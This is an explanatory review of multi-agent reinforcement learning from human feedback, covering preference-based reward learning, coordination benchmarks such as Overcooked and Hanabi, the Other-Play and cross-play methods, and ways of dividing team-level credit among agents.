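# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with human feedback: training agents to coordinate reliably and as people intend

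## What does it mean to train a team of agents with people in the loop?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts towards whatever brings more reward. Researchers have applied the method to driverless cars, traffic signals, factory lines and team games.

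Writing a reward for a team of agents is hard, and Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. A reward that arrives only when the team finishes its task offers no guidance along the way. A more detailed reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task, especially when the agents have different jobs. For example, someone has to decide how many points one robot should earn for exploring and another for standing guard. And nobody knows how to write a formula for some of the things people want, such as "fluid teamwork".

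Training a team of agents with people in the loop means that people's judgements, advice, recorded behaviour or play change what the agents learn. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, rightly argue that all reinforcement learning involves people, since a person defines the problem, picks the reward and decides when the agent is ready for use. But the narrower sense is more useful for comparing methods, because the broader one covers every method.

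### The Markov game

The standard model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. It has a set of agents, a set of environment states, and a set of actions for each agent. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, and all agents act simultaneously. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_t^i$, and these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. A transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives a reward $r_t^i$. In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward.

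An agent's policy $\pi^i$ is its rule for turning what it observes into actions, or into probabilities over actions. The joint policy $\pi$ is the policies of all the agents taken together. Each agent's aim is a high expected return, the total reward with later rewards counting for less:

$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t^i \;\middle|\; \pi^i, \pi^{-i}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Some papers drop the discount and stop the game after a fixed number of steps. The symbol $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. Most of the difficulty in this field arises because an agent's policy has no value until somebody specifies its teammates.

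An agent often sees only part of the state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the cooperative version of this problem, in which each agent chooses actions based on its own past actions and observations. Finding the best joint policy then takes an enormous amount of computation. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, a three-step game allows each agent 128 deterministic policies, which makes 16,384 pairs. A five-step game has more than four quintillion pairs.

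Game theory supplies a notion of a settled outcome. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance from that condition with the Nash gap, which adds up what each agent could gain by deviating alone:

$$\text{Nash-gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\pi'^i} J^i(\pi'^i, \pi^{-i}) - J^i(\pi)\right]$$

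Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped corridor must each walk clockwise or anticlockwise. If both go clockwise, the team earns 10. If both go anticlockwise, which is the longer way round, it earns 4. If they meet head-on, it earns nothing. The head-on outcome has a Nash gap of 14, because one cook could gain 10 by turning round and the other could gain 4. Both matching outcomes have a gap of zero, including the one worth 4. So an equilibrium is stable, but it might not be the best the team could do or what anybody wanted.

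### Training together, acting apart

One way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent that chooses every member's action. The number of joint actions then grows exponentially with team size, so five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions at every step. The opposite approach is to let each agent learn alone, but then each must adapt to teammates whose behaviour keeps changing.

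Most cooperative methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a design principle that many algorithms share. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's actions. Once deployed, each agent acts on its own observations and any messages the setting allows.

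The simplest method that works this way is value decomposition, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced in its modern form. It rests on action values. An action value $Q$ estimates the return from taking an action in a given situation and carrying on from there. Sunehag and colleagues approximate the team's value by a sum of one term per agent, where $h^i$ is agent $i$'s history:

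$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h^i, a^i)$$

During training, the algorithm compares the sum of the agents' terms with the team's reward and adjusts all the terms to reduce the error. After training, each agent keeps its own term and picks the action that maximizes it. Because the terms are added together, these separate choices also maximize the sum, so no central controller has to search the joint actions.

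The drawback is that a sum cannot express that one cook's choice is good only if the other makes the same choice. In the corridor, no four numbers (one per cook and direction) add up to 10 and 4 for the matching pairs and to zero for both mismatches. If training visits all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum still favours clockwise for both cooks, so the method works here. But if both directions were worth 10, the best-fitting sum would give every combination a value of 5, and neither cook's term would favour a direction. Amato notes that plain sums often do worse than more flexible ways of combining the terms, and that researchers mostly keep them as a baseline.

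### Learning a reward from comparisons

All of this assumes that a reward exists. The best-known way to train without one comes from work on single agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based their method on the observation that people can often recognise behaviour they cannot demonstrate or define. The method has three steps, which run at the same time.

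1. Collect comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that there is no comparing them.
2. Fit a reward model. A neural network $\hat r$ learns to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour so that the clips people preferred have the higher totals.
3. Optimise the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the predicted reward.

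The link between rewards and choices in the fitting step is the Bradley–Terry model. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, made up of observations $o$ and actions $a$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Their version also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes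 even when one clip is plainly better.

Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours on a whole task. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which it is unclear how to write a reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a synthetic judge, a script that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Such scripts are common in this field and useful for checking an algorithm, but they don't reproduce people's fatigue, their disagreements with one another or their preferences that the reward leaves out.

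With several agents, the same three steps raise difficulties that a single learner does not face. One is that each agent's environment keeps changing, because it includes teammates that are also learning. An action that worked earlier may later fail, and Amato points out that independent learners may never converge for this reason. Preference learning adds another source of change, because the reward model is also updated as new comparisons come in.

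Feedback on a whole team also makes it hard to assign credit, because a person who prefers one clip of a team to another has not said which agent made the difference. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. When the weaker player shoots, the result is usually worse, so that player learns not to shoot at all and becomes what they call a "lazy agent". One remedy is to ask for a separate judgement of each agent. Zhang and colleagues give each player its own preference label and its own Bradley–Terry formula, and Mu and colleagues give each agent its own evaluator.

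Finally, several solutions can be equally good but incompatible. Suppose "both clockwise" and "both anticlockwise" are each worth 10 in the corridor. If one team learns the first and another learns the second, a cook from one team will collide with a cook from the other. A solution that works only if everyone follows it is called a convention. More comparisons do not necessarily help, because a judge with no preference about direction will mark the two clips as equal, and the reward model will learn that direction makes no difference.

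### Where people enter

*SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025), a software platform for experiments with people and learning agents, lists human roles including annotator, teacher, controller, collaborator and stakeholder. For teams, most of these roles involve judging behaviour, advising, supplying behaviour data, or playing as a partner.

Judging requires the least skill from people, though not necessarily the least effort. Mu and colleagues argue that assessing a whole team at once overwhelms evaluators when attackers, defenders and supporters all do different things. Their own "teachers" can be scripts or rules of thumb instead of humans, so an experiment on learning from judgements may involve no human judgement.

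Through advice and correction, a person can say what should change, which they cannot do through a comparison. In *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training pauses periodically so that a person can watch a recording of the team and comment in ordinary language. A language model identifies which agent each comment concerns and turns the comment into an extra reward. For example, if the person says that the red chef in a cooking game should fetch the onion, that chef then gets less reward the farther it is from the onion. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions other forms of guidance, such as direct commands.

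People can also supply behaviour data by doing the task themselves while a computer records them. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game over the internet, with about 16 usable games for each kitchen. They trained a model to copy the recorded actions (behaviour cloning), then trained an agent with that model as its partner. The recordings show only how people tend to move, and nobody in this setup says what good play is.

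The last role is to play on the team. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent. They played after the agents had been trained, so they tested the agents without changing them. Playing with agents is part of the loop in the narrower sense only when the games are then used for training, which the same paper suggests as a next step.

Besides the role people play, methods differ in when people give feedback. Zhang and colleagues use preference data collected before training, and the learner cannot request more. Wang and colleagues return to the person during training, at most five times. A fixed dataset is convenient and reusable, but as the agents improve, they reach situations that no one has judged, where the reward model is prone to errors. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons throughout training kept their agent from exploiting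 such errors, but this requires a person to be available while the agents learn.

### Overcooked

The cooking game in that study has become the usual test of coordination with people. Carroll and colleagues simplified the commercial video game Overcooked so that two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, regardless of who did the work. A cook has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. A round lasts 400 timesteps, and a score of 200 means the pair delivered ten soups in that time.

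*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses the five original kitchens, each of which causes a different kind of trouble:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space with a single pot, and the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving point, so it pays to divide the work.
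- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. The cooks have to circulate in compatible directions, much like the pair in the corridor.
- Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. One side has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and the serving area, and everything has to cross a counter.
- Counter Circuit is a loop around a long counter. The efficient plan, which is not obvious, is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round.

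The learned policies of Carroll and colleagues receive a complete description of the kitchen at every step, but not of what their partner is about to do. This makes the game a fairly clean test of coordination.

The name covers several variants, so you can rarely compare raw scores across papers. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) awards 1 point per dish and runs for 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues use their own kitchens, where agents chop vegetables for salads.

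### What "robust" and "aligned" can mean

Papers in this field promise "robust" coordination in at least three senses, and success in one implies little about the others.

An agent is robust to new partners if it still does well with partners it has never played with. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend not to be. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, such agents scored well together but much worse with a model of human play. Playing with real people is a stricter test, and *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) treats it as the gold standard.

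Robustness to new environments here means coordinating well in kitchens the agent has not trained in. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for every layout, so their results don't show whether an agent can do this. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 layouts for training and tested agents on five unseen ones. The partner in those tests was a human proxy, a model standing in for a person.

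Robustness to faulty feedback means tolerating errors from the people or scripts that guide training. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) addresses corrupted data in a fixed dataset, and Wang and colleagues give less weight to rewards that came from poor advice. An agent that tolerates bad labels could still fail to coordinate with any unfamiliar partner.

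Calling a team "aligned" leaves open whose wishes count. A team may do what the people who judge it want, or what the people who join it want, and either can differ from what earns a high score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds kitchens with tomatoes and a choice of orders, where a human partner may have a favourite dish. If that partner wants to make tomato soup and the agent keeps putting onions in the pot, the team may still score points, but the agent has spoiled its partner's plan.

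The judge and the partner can also want different things. Someone watching clips might prefer those in which the agent makes every delivery, because more soups go out, while the person playing would have liked to deliver a few. Training on the watcher's labels will then make the agent increasingly annoying to its partner. The Nash gap cannot reveal this problem, because it is calculated from the rewards that the designers or their chosen judges have supplied.

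## Why do agents that coordinate well with each other fail with people?

Self-play trains agents only with copies of themselves or with the partners they learn alongside. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and Carroll and colleagues explain why that success doesn't carry over to cooperation. When one side's loss is the other's gain, an agent that expects perfect play can only benefit from a person's mistake, but in a cooperative game the mistake hurts both. In their example, an agent chooses a branch where a sensible partner would bring the team 8 points, but the partner takes the wrong turn and the team gets 1, the worst outcome available.

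But a team can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, because agents develop habits in self-play that an outsider has no way to guess.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The team scores the lever's value if both players pull the same one, and nothing otherwise.

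Suppose two agents train together and begin by pulling levers roughly at random. Each of the nine better levers then earns a player about 0.10 per pull on average, since the partner pulls the same lever one time in ten, and the odd lever earns about 0.09. The starting policies are never exactly even, so one player happens to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the rest. The other player then does slightly better by pulling lever 4 and shifts towards it, which makes it better still for the first. Eventually both always pull lever 4 and earn 1 every time. With a different random start, they could have settled on lever 7.

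When two players from separate training runs are paired, each has already settled on one of nine equally good levers, so they match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9, about eight times as much, if both had pulled the odd lever. Self-play steers players away from that lever because a pair that trains together can always agree on a better one.

### Other-Play

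The argument for pulling the 0.9 lever rests on symmetry. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping levers 4 and 7 is a symmetry, so two strangers can't use the game's description to choose between them. They can single out the 0.9 lever because swapping it with lever 4 would change the rewards.

Hu and colleagues turned this into a training method called Other-Play. The agent maximizes its expected return with a partner whose policy has been through a random relabelling $\phi$, drawn from the set $\Phi$ of all the game's symmetries:

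$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

The policy "always pull lever 4" has an expected return of 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine better levers. The policy "always pull the 0.9 lever" has a return of 0.9, because relabelling doesn't change it. During training, the algorithm gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode, which stops the agents from basing a convention on the labels.

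Hu and colleagues argue that if both designers use Other-Play, neither gains by switching to another learning rule, and that no other stable arrangement scores higher. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal. The argument also assumes that the players share no labels or landmarks, but real levers have positions and colours, and two people might both choose the leftmost one. Designers have to know the symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) offers a way to learn a broader set of them. Even if designers know every symmetry, Other-Play can have several best policies that are incompatible with one another, as Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Most importantly for play with people, the partner must also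 have prepared to play with strangers. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever scores nothing with someone who is used to pulling lever 4.

### Cross-play

Researchers test whether a training method produces private conventions by training several agents separately and then pairing them up, which is called cross-play. They compare the scores from these pairings with the scores each agent gets with its own training partner.

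Hu and colleagues ran this test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must play cards in the right order. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. A hint can convey much more if both players know a code.

In the card game Hanabi, agents trained by a strong self-play method scored 23.97 with the partners they trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from separate training runs. In one such pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, applied here by shuffling the colours during training, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict which cards were playable, the score reached 22.07.

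Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easily run proxy for play with people, since an agent that cannot work with others trained by the same method is unlikely to work with a human. However, a good cross-play score is much weaker evidence of success with people than a bad score is of failure. They had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and the self-play agent 9.15, even though they had picked the self-play agent for its cross-play results and it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

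A later method is a clearer example of the same problem. Forkel and colleagues raised the bonus that agents receive in training for keeping their choices random. They proved that, for an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats symmetrical options alike. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind in Hanabi. The agents scored 24.43 in cross-play, which is almost perfect, but 11.64 with bots trained on recordings of human games.

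Cross-play does seem reliable for what it measures. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared 11 versions of Other-Play with different programming details, using another cooperative card game, Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with others from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. So agents that share a training method can cope with differences in how it is programmed, at least in this game, but people don't follow that method at all.

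### The conventions people bring

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people each play three games of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The players didn't know which agent was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and understood it better. Of eight direct comparisons, all but mental workload favoured SmartBot.

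The 19 experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them totalled 70 points with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant said of the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

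Siu and colleagues trace this to the assumption that partners meet as strangers with only the rules to go on. Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. SmartBot has an advantage because it uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). Siu and colleagues compared only one agent of each type, so their study cannot show that people dislike learned teammates in general.

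*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures how much people rely on conventions. For every card played, it calculates the chance that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who fail less often than this are probably reading extra meaning into the hints. In 425 online games, people failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted. Across five levels of agents, each trained to read more into hints than the last, this gap rose from about 2 points to 22.

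The difference between people and the best agents came mostly from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch. None of the agents learned to use these hints. The players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably rely on them less. But an agent working from the rules alone has little chance of discovering conventions that people learn from one another.

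### Cooking with a model of a person

Hanabi hides information, so players almost unavoidably develop some kind of code. In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, but Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that self-play agents still struggled with people.

Carroll and colleagues trained two models to imitate people, each on a separate half of their recordings of human play. One served as a training partner and the other as the human proxy in the tests. An agent learned first in self-play and then increasingly with the training partner, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let it do all the work. For comparison, they trained some agents only in self-play and others in a population of three. They also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test proxy to show what score was achievable.

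When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population agents struggled even to match a plain copy of human play. The agent trained with the cloned partner did much better and came closer to the gold standard.

The results with 60 real people were similar but weaker. The agent trained with the cloned partner beat both rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage over both self-play (p = .01) and the population agents (p < .01) was statistically significant. That analysis left out 41 games, many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the difference by adapting to the agents. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving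 area even when a person stood in it, and people learned to step aside.

Two of the failures they describe seem to have different causes. In Coordination Ring, as in the lever game, self-play agents relied on a convention their partners didn't share. They expected traffic to flow in one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had only used the top pot, so it stood waiting there while the person filled the bottom one. It might never have learned what to do when the soup is in the other pot.

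### Conventions or missing states?

Carroll and colleagues had considered that second explanation. A cloned partner behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so it might help simply by leading the learner into more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because population training and a planner that can handle any state had similar trouble, but they did not rule it out.

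In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in Overcooked fail with new partners mostly because they encounter states they never saw in training. Their first example is a guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. The players need no convention, since even always means cat, but self-play pairs still failed in cross-play because each Bob had seen only the bulbs for the buttons his own Alice preferred. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

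They then trained ten Overcooked agents in a similar way. At ten points during training, they let all the agents play with one another and saved every tenth state. Each agent then went back to self-play, but started its games from randomly chosen saved states. No agent learned while playing with another, so the agents could not develop a shared convention directly.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner / cross-play | Gap | With saved states: own partner / cross-play | Gap |
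|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

The evidence is convincing for Forced Coordination, but Gessler and colleagues overstate their results when they say they nearly closed the gap in every kitchen. About 40% of the gap remains in Counter Circuit and 60% in Coordination Ring, where the cooks most need to agree on a direction. The agents in the test were also the ones whose games had supplied the saved states, so a real stranger could still create situations that none of them had seen.

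The experiment involved no people, but Gessler and colleagues also played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained with a cloned partner. In Cramped Room, putting plates on several counters was enough to make agents stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. Separately trained agents have almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores in that kitchen, so cross-play would not have revealed the weakness.

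OvercookedV2 provides a proper test of conventions because cooks see only their surroundings and sometimes only one of them can see the recipe. Self-play agents invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and delivered the wrong dish when a new partner didn't know the code. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 in cross-play, and training with saved states raised the cross-play score only to −17. So states missing from training account for much of the failure when both partners see everything, but conventions matter far more when one partner knows something the other needs.

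### What would fix it

If an agent fails with people because it meets states it never saw in training, wider experience should be enough, without any information about people. Varied starting positions, erratic partners or training across many kitchens could provide it. Wider experience alone will not solve the problem if the agent fails because it doesn't know its partner's conventions. An agent that has seen every lever pulled still doesn't know which one a new partner will pull. It needs a rule that leads strangers to the same choice, evidence of what its partner does, or the ability to work out a convention during the game.

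Agents may fail with people because people lead them into unfamiliar states or because people follow unfamiliar conventions. A direct test would train one agent with a partner that imitates recorded human play and another with a partner that is just as erratic but not humanlike. If both agents did equally well with people, the human recordings would have helped only by adding variety. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Gessler and colleagues ran this comparison. Training with a varied population of partners can't separate these explanations, because it exposes the agent to new states and new conventions at once.

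Chirra and colleagues offer newer evidence that information about conventions matters. They asked language models to write a policy as a computer program and gave each up to two hours to improve it. The models could test their programs only in self-play but were told to prepare for unknown partners. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen just described, programs from four leading models scored between 129 and 137 in cross-play, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 46.

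In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 when paired with a bot that follows the conventions human players publish. When the model could read a description of those conventions before writing its program, the score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The same description did not help with bots trained on recordings of human games. The score with those bots was 19.34 without the description and 18.17 with it. They may follow the published conventions less strictly than a program written to obey them.

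## How do people's judgements become a reward for a whole team?

When a judge picks the better of two clips of a team, the answer covers several agents at once. Suppose two cooks earn a total of 3 points in one clip and 2 in another. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. That prediction is the same whether the first cook contributed 2 of the 3 points or none of them. A reward model could even move any amount $c$ from one cook to the other and fit the labels just as well, because the total stays the same:

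$$\hat r^1 + \hat r^2 = (\hat r^1 + c) + (\hat r^2 - c)$$

Collecting more team-level labels cannot determine how the total reward divides between the cooks, because $c$ can differ in every situation. The learner needs either an assumption about that division or a judge who assesses each agent separately. One useful assumption is that each cook's reward depends only on what that cook sees and does. If the first cook sees and does the same things in two clips but the second cook doesn't, any preference between the clips must be due to the second cook.

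### When only one cook gets the credit

The split makes no difference to an algorithm that trains every agent on the team's total. But when each agent learns from its own reward, the split can determine whether the team cooperates at all. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained pairs of agents in Forced Coordination, the Overcooked kitchen where one cook has the onions and the other has the pots. Delivering a three-onion soup earned 20 points, which the cooks split. They also received bonuses of 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it was useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

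The cooks averaged 65.6 points a round from deliveries, or just over three soups, when they shared these bonuses equally, but only 0.4 points when each bonus went solely to the cook who acted. The cook with the onions can't reach a pot, so under individual bonuses it earned nothing for passing them over and had little reason to do so. Its partner could still collect 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, valid or not. In 150 test rounds, pairs trained with individual bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless, and 386 contained a single onion.

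Urgun and Gungor repeated the test with a better reward written by the language model GPT-6.1 Sol. This reward gave 4.5 points to the cook who put an ingredient in the pot and 1.5 to the cook who supplied it. When they gave all 6 points to the cook at the pot instead, the average score fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4. Useful ingredient placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 a round.

Designers and a language model wrote the rewards directly in these experiments, so nobody judged any clips. But both ways of sharing the bonuses give the team the same total, so a reward model fitted to team-level labels could learn either one.

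### One label for the whole team

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, keep the team-level label and divide the credit through value decomposition. Their method learns from a fixed set of recordings and skips the separate reward model. It relies on a link between rewards and action values. The reward at any moment equals the value of the joint action minus the discounted value of the situation that follows:

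$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a}) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\right]$$

Here $V_{\text{tot}}$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q_{\text{tot}}$ over the available joint actions. Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted choice between two clips in terms of values alone, so training can fit the values directly to the recorded choices.

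The team's value is a weighted sum of the agents' values:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w_i\,q_i(s_i,a_i) + b, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

$V_{\text{tot}}$ has the same form. Because no weight is negative, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. A small network sets the weights from the current situation, so the mixture is more flexible than the plain sum used by Sunehag and colleagues. Keeping the mixture linear also makes training more stable. For fixed weights, the preference objective is concave in the agents' values, so training cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Bui and colleagues prove that a two-layer mixing network loses this guarantee.

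Each agent learns its policy by copying its own actions from the recordings, giving more weight to moments when the team's joint action was better than expected. The logarithm of a joint action's probability is the sum of the agents' own log-probabilities, so the agents can learn separately and still reach the best combined solution to this weighted copying problem. However, every agent receives the same weight at a given moment, so if one cook idles while the other makes an excellent move, the method copies the idling too. The method favours an action only if it accompanies good joint play more often than bad play across the recordings.

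Bui and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft battles, where each agent controls one unit, and on simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, where each agent controls some of the joints. They found no human-labelled preference data for teams, so they produced labels in two ways. A rule preferred whichever clip came from the better set of recordings, and for StarCraft, GPT-4o also chose between written descriptions of the clips. These are some of the results with the rule's labels:

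| Task | Reward model first, then policy | Plain sum of values | O-MAPL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCraft, "corridor" (% won) | 49.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| StarCraft, Protoss 10 v 11 (% won) | 18.6 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| StarCraft, Zerg 20 v 20 (% won) | 5.7 | 22.5 | 24.8 |
| MuJoCo Hopper (return) | 890 | 847 | 1,114 |
| MuJoCo Ant (return) | 1,334 | 1,376 | 1,406 |
| MuJoCo HalfCheetah (return) | 4,234 | 4,288 | 4,382 |

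Averaged over 19 StarCraft scenarios, O-MAPL's win rate was 10.6 percentage points higher than that of the method with a separate reward model, but only 2.6 points higher than that of the version that adds the agents' values with equal weights. So most of the improvement probably comes from skipping the reward model, and the learned weights add little. On the robots, only the difference on Hopper is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

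O-MAPL did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's in 18 of the 19 scenarios. This is plausible because the rule ranks a dull stretch of an expert recording above a good stretch of a mediocre one, whereas GPT-4o's labels could be based on what happened in the clip, including the units' health and positions.

### Comparing agents with one another

Another way to settle the split is to ask which agent contributed more. Kang and colleagues introduced a "dual-preference" method in 2024 that compares agents as well as trajectories. In a team of two, the total and the difference between the agents together determine what each contributed, though neither does alone. If the total is 3 and agent 1 is 1 point ahead of agent 2, they contributed 2 and 1.

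This works only if the agents' contributions can be compared, and Mu and colleagues object that they often can't be. In Forced Coordination, for example, a judge would have to decide whether passing an onion is worth more than putting it in the pot, although the soup needs both.

Comparisons make more sense in a swarm of identical boats, the setting of *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In its simulation, five unmanned boats defend an island against five faster attackers. A judge reviews an episode and marks each defender as good or poor. Each pairing of a good boat with a poor one counts as a comparison, so an episode with three good boats and two poor ones yields six. The Bradley–Terry formula is therefore applied to two agents instead of two clips, and it gives the chance that one boat ranks above another based on the difference between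 their rewards.

Kim and colleagues sort the feedback into three types. Intra-agent feedback concerns one boat's behaviour, such as whether it stays inside a set circle. Inter-agent feedback concerns how boats affect one another, such as whether their paths cross dangerously. Intra-team feedback concerns the group's strategy, such as whether each attacker has one defender assigned to it. The types help judges organise what they see, but the reward model learns from all three in the same way.

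For each type, Kim and colleagues chose one criterion and used a script written by ChatGPT to label 10,000 episodes. They compared reward models trained on team-level and agent-level labels, then fine-tuned the boats with the agent-level model. The last two columns show how well the boats met each criterion before and after fine-tuning.

| Criterion | Reward model accuracy, team labels | Reward model accuracy, agent labels | Criterion met before | Criterion met after |
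|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay in the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
| Don't cross paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| One defender per attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% | 59.9% |

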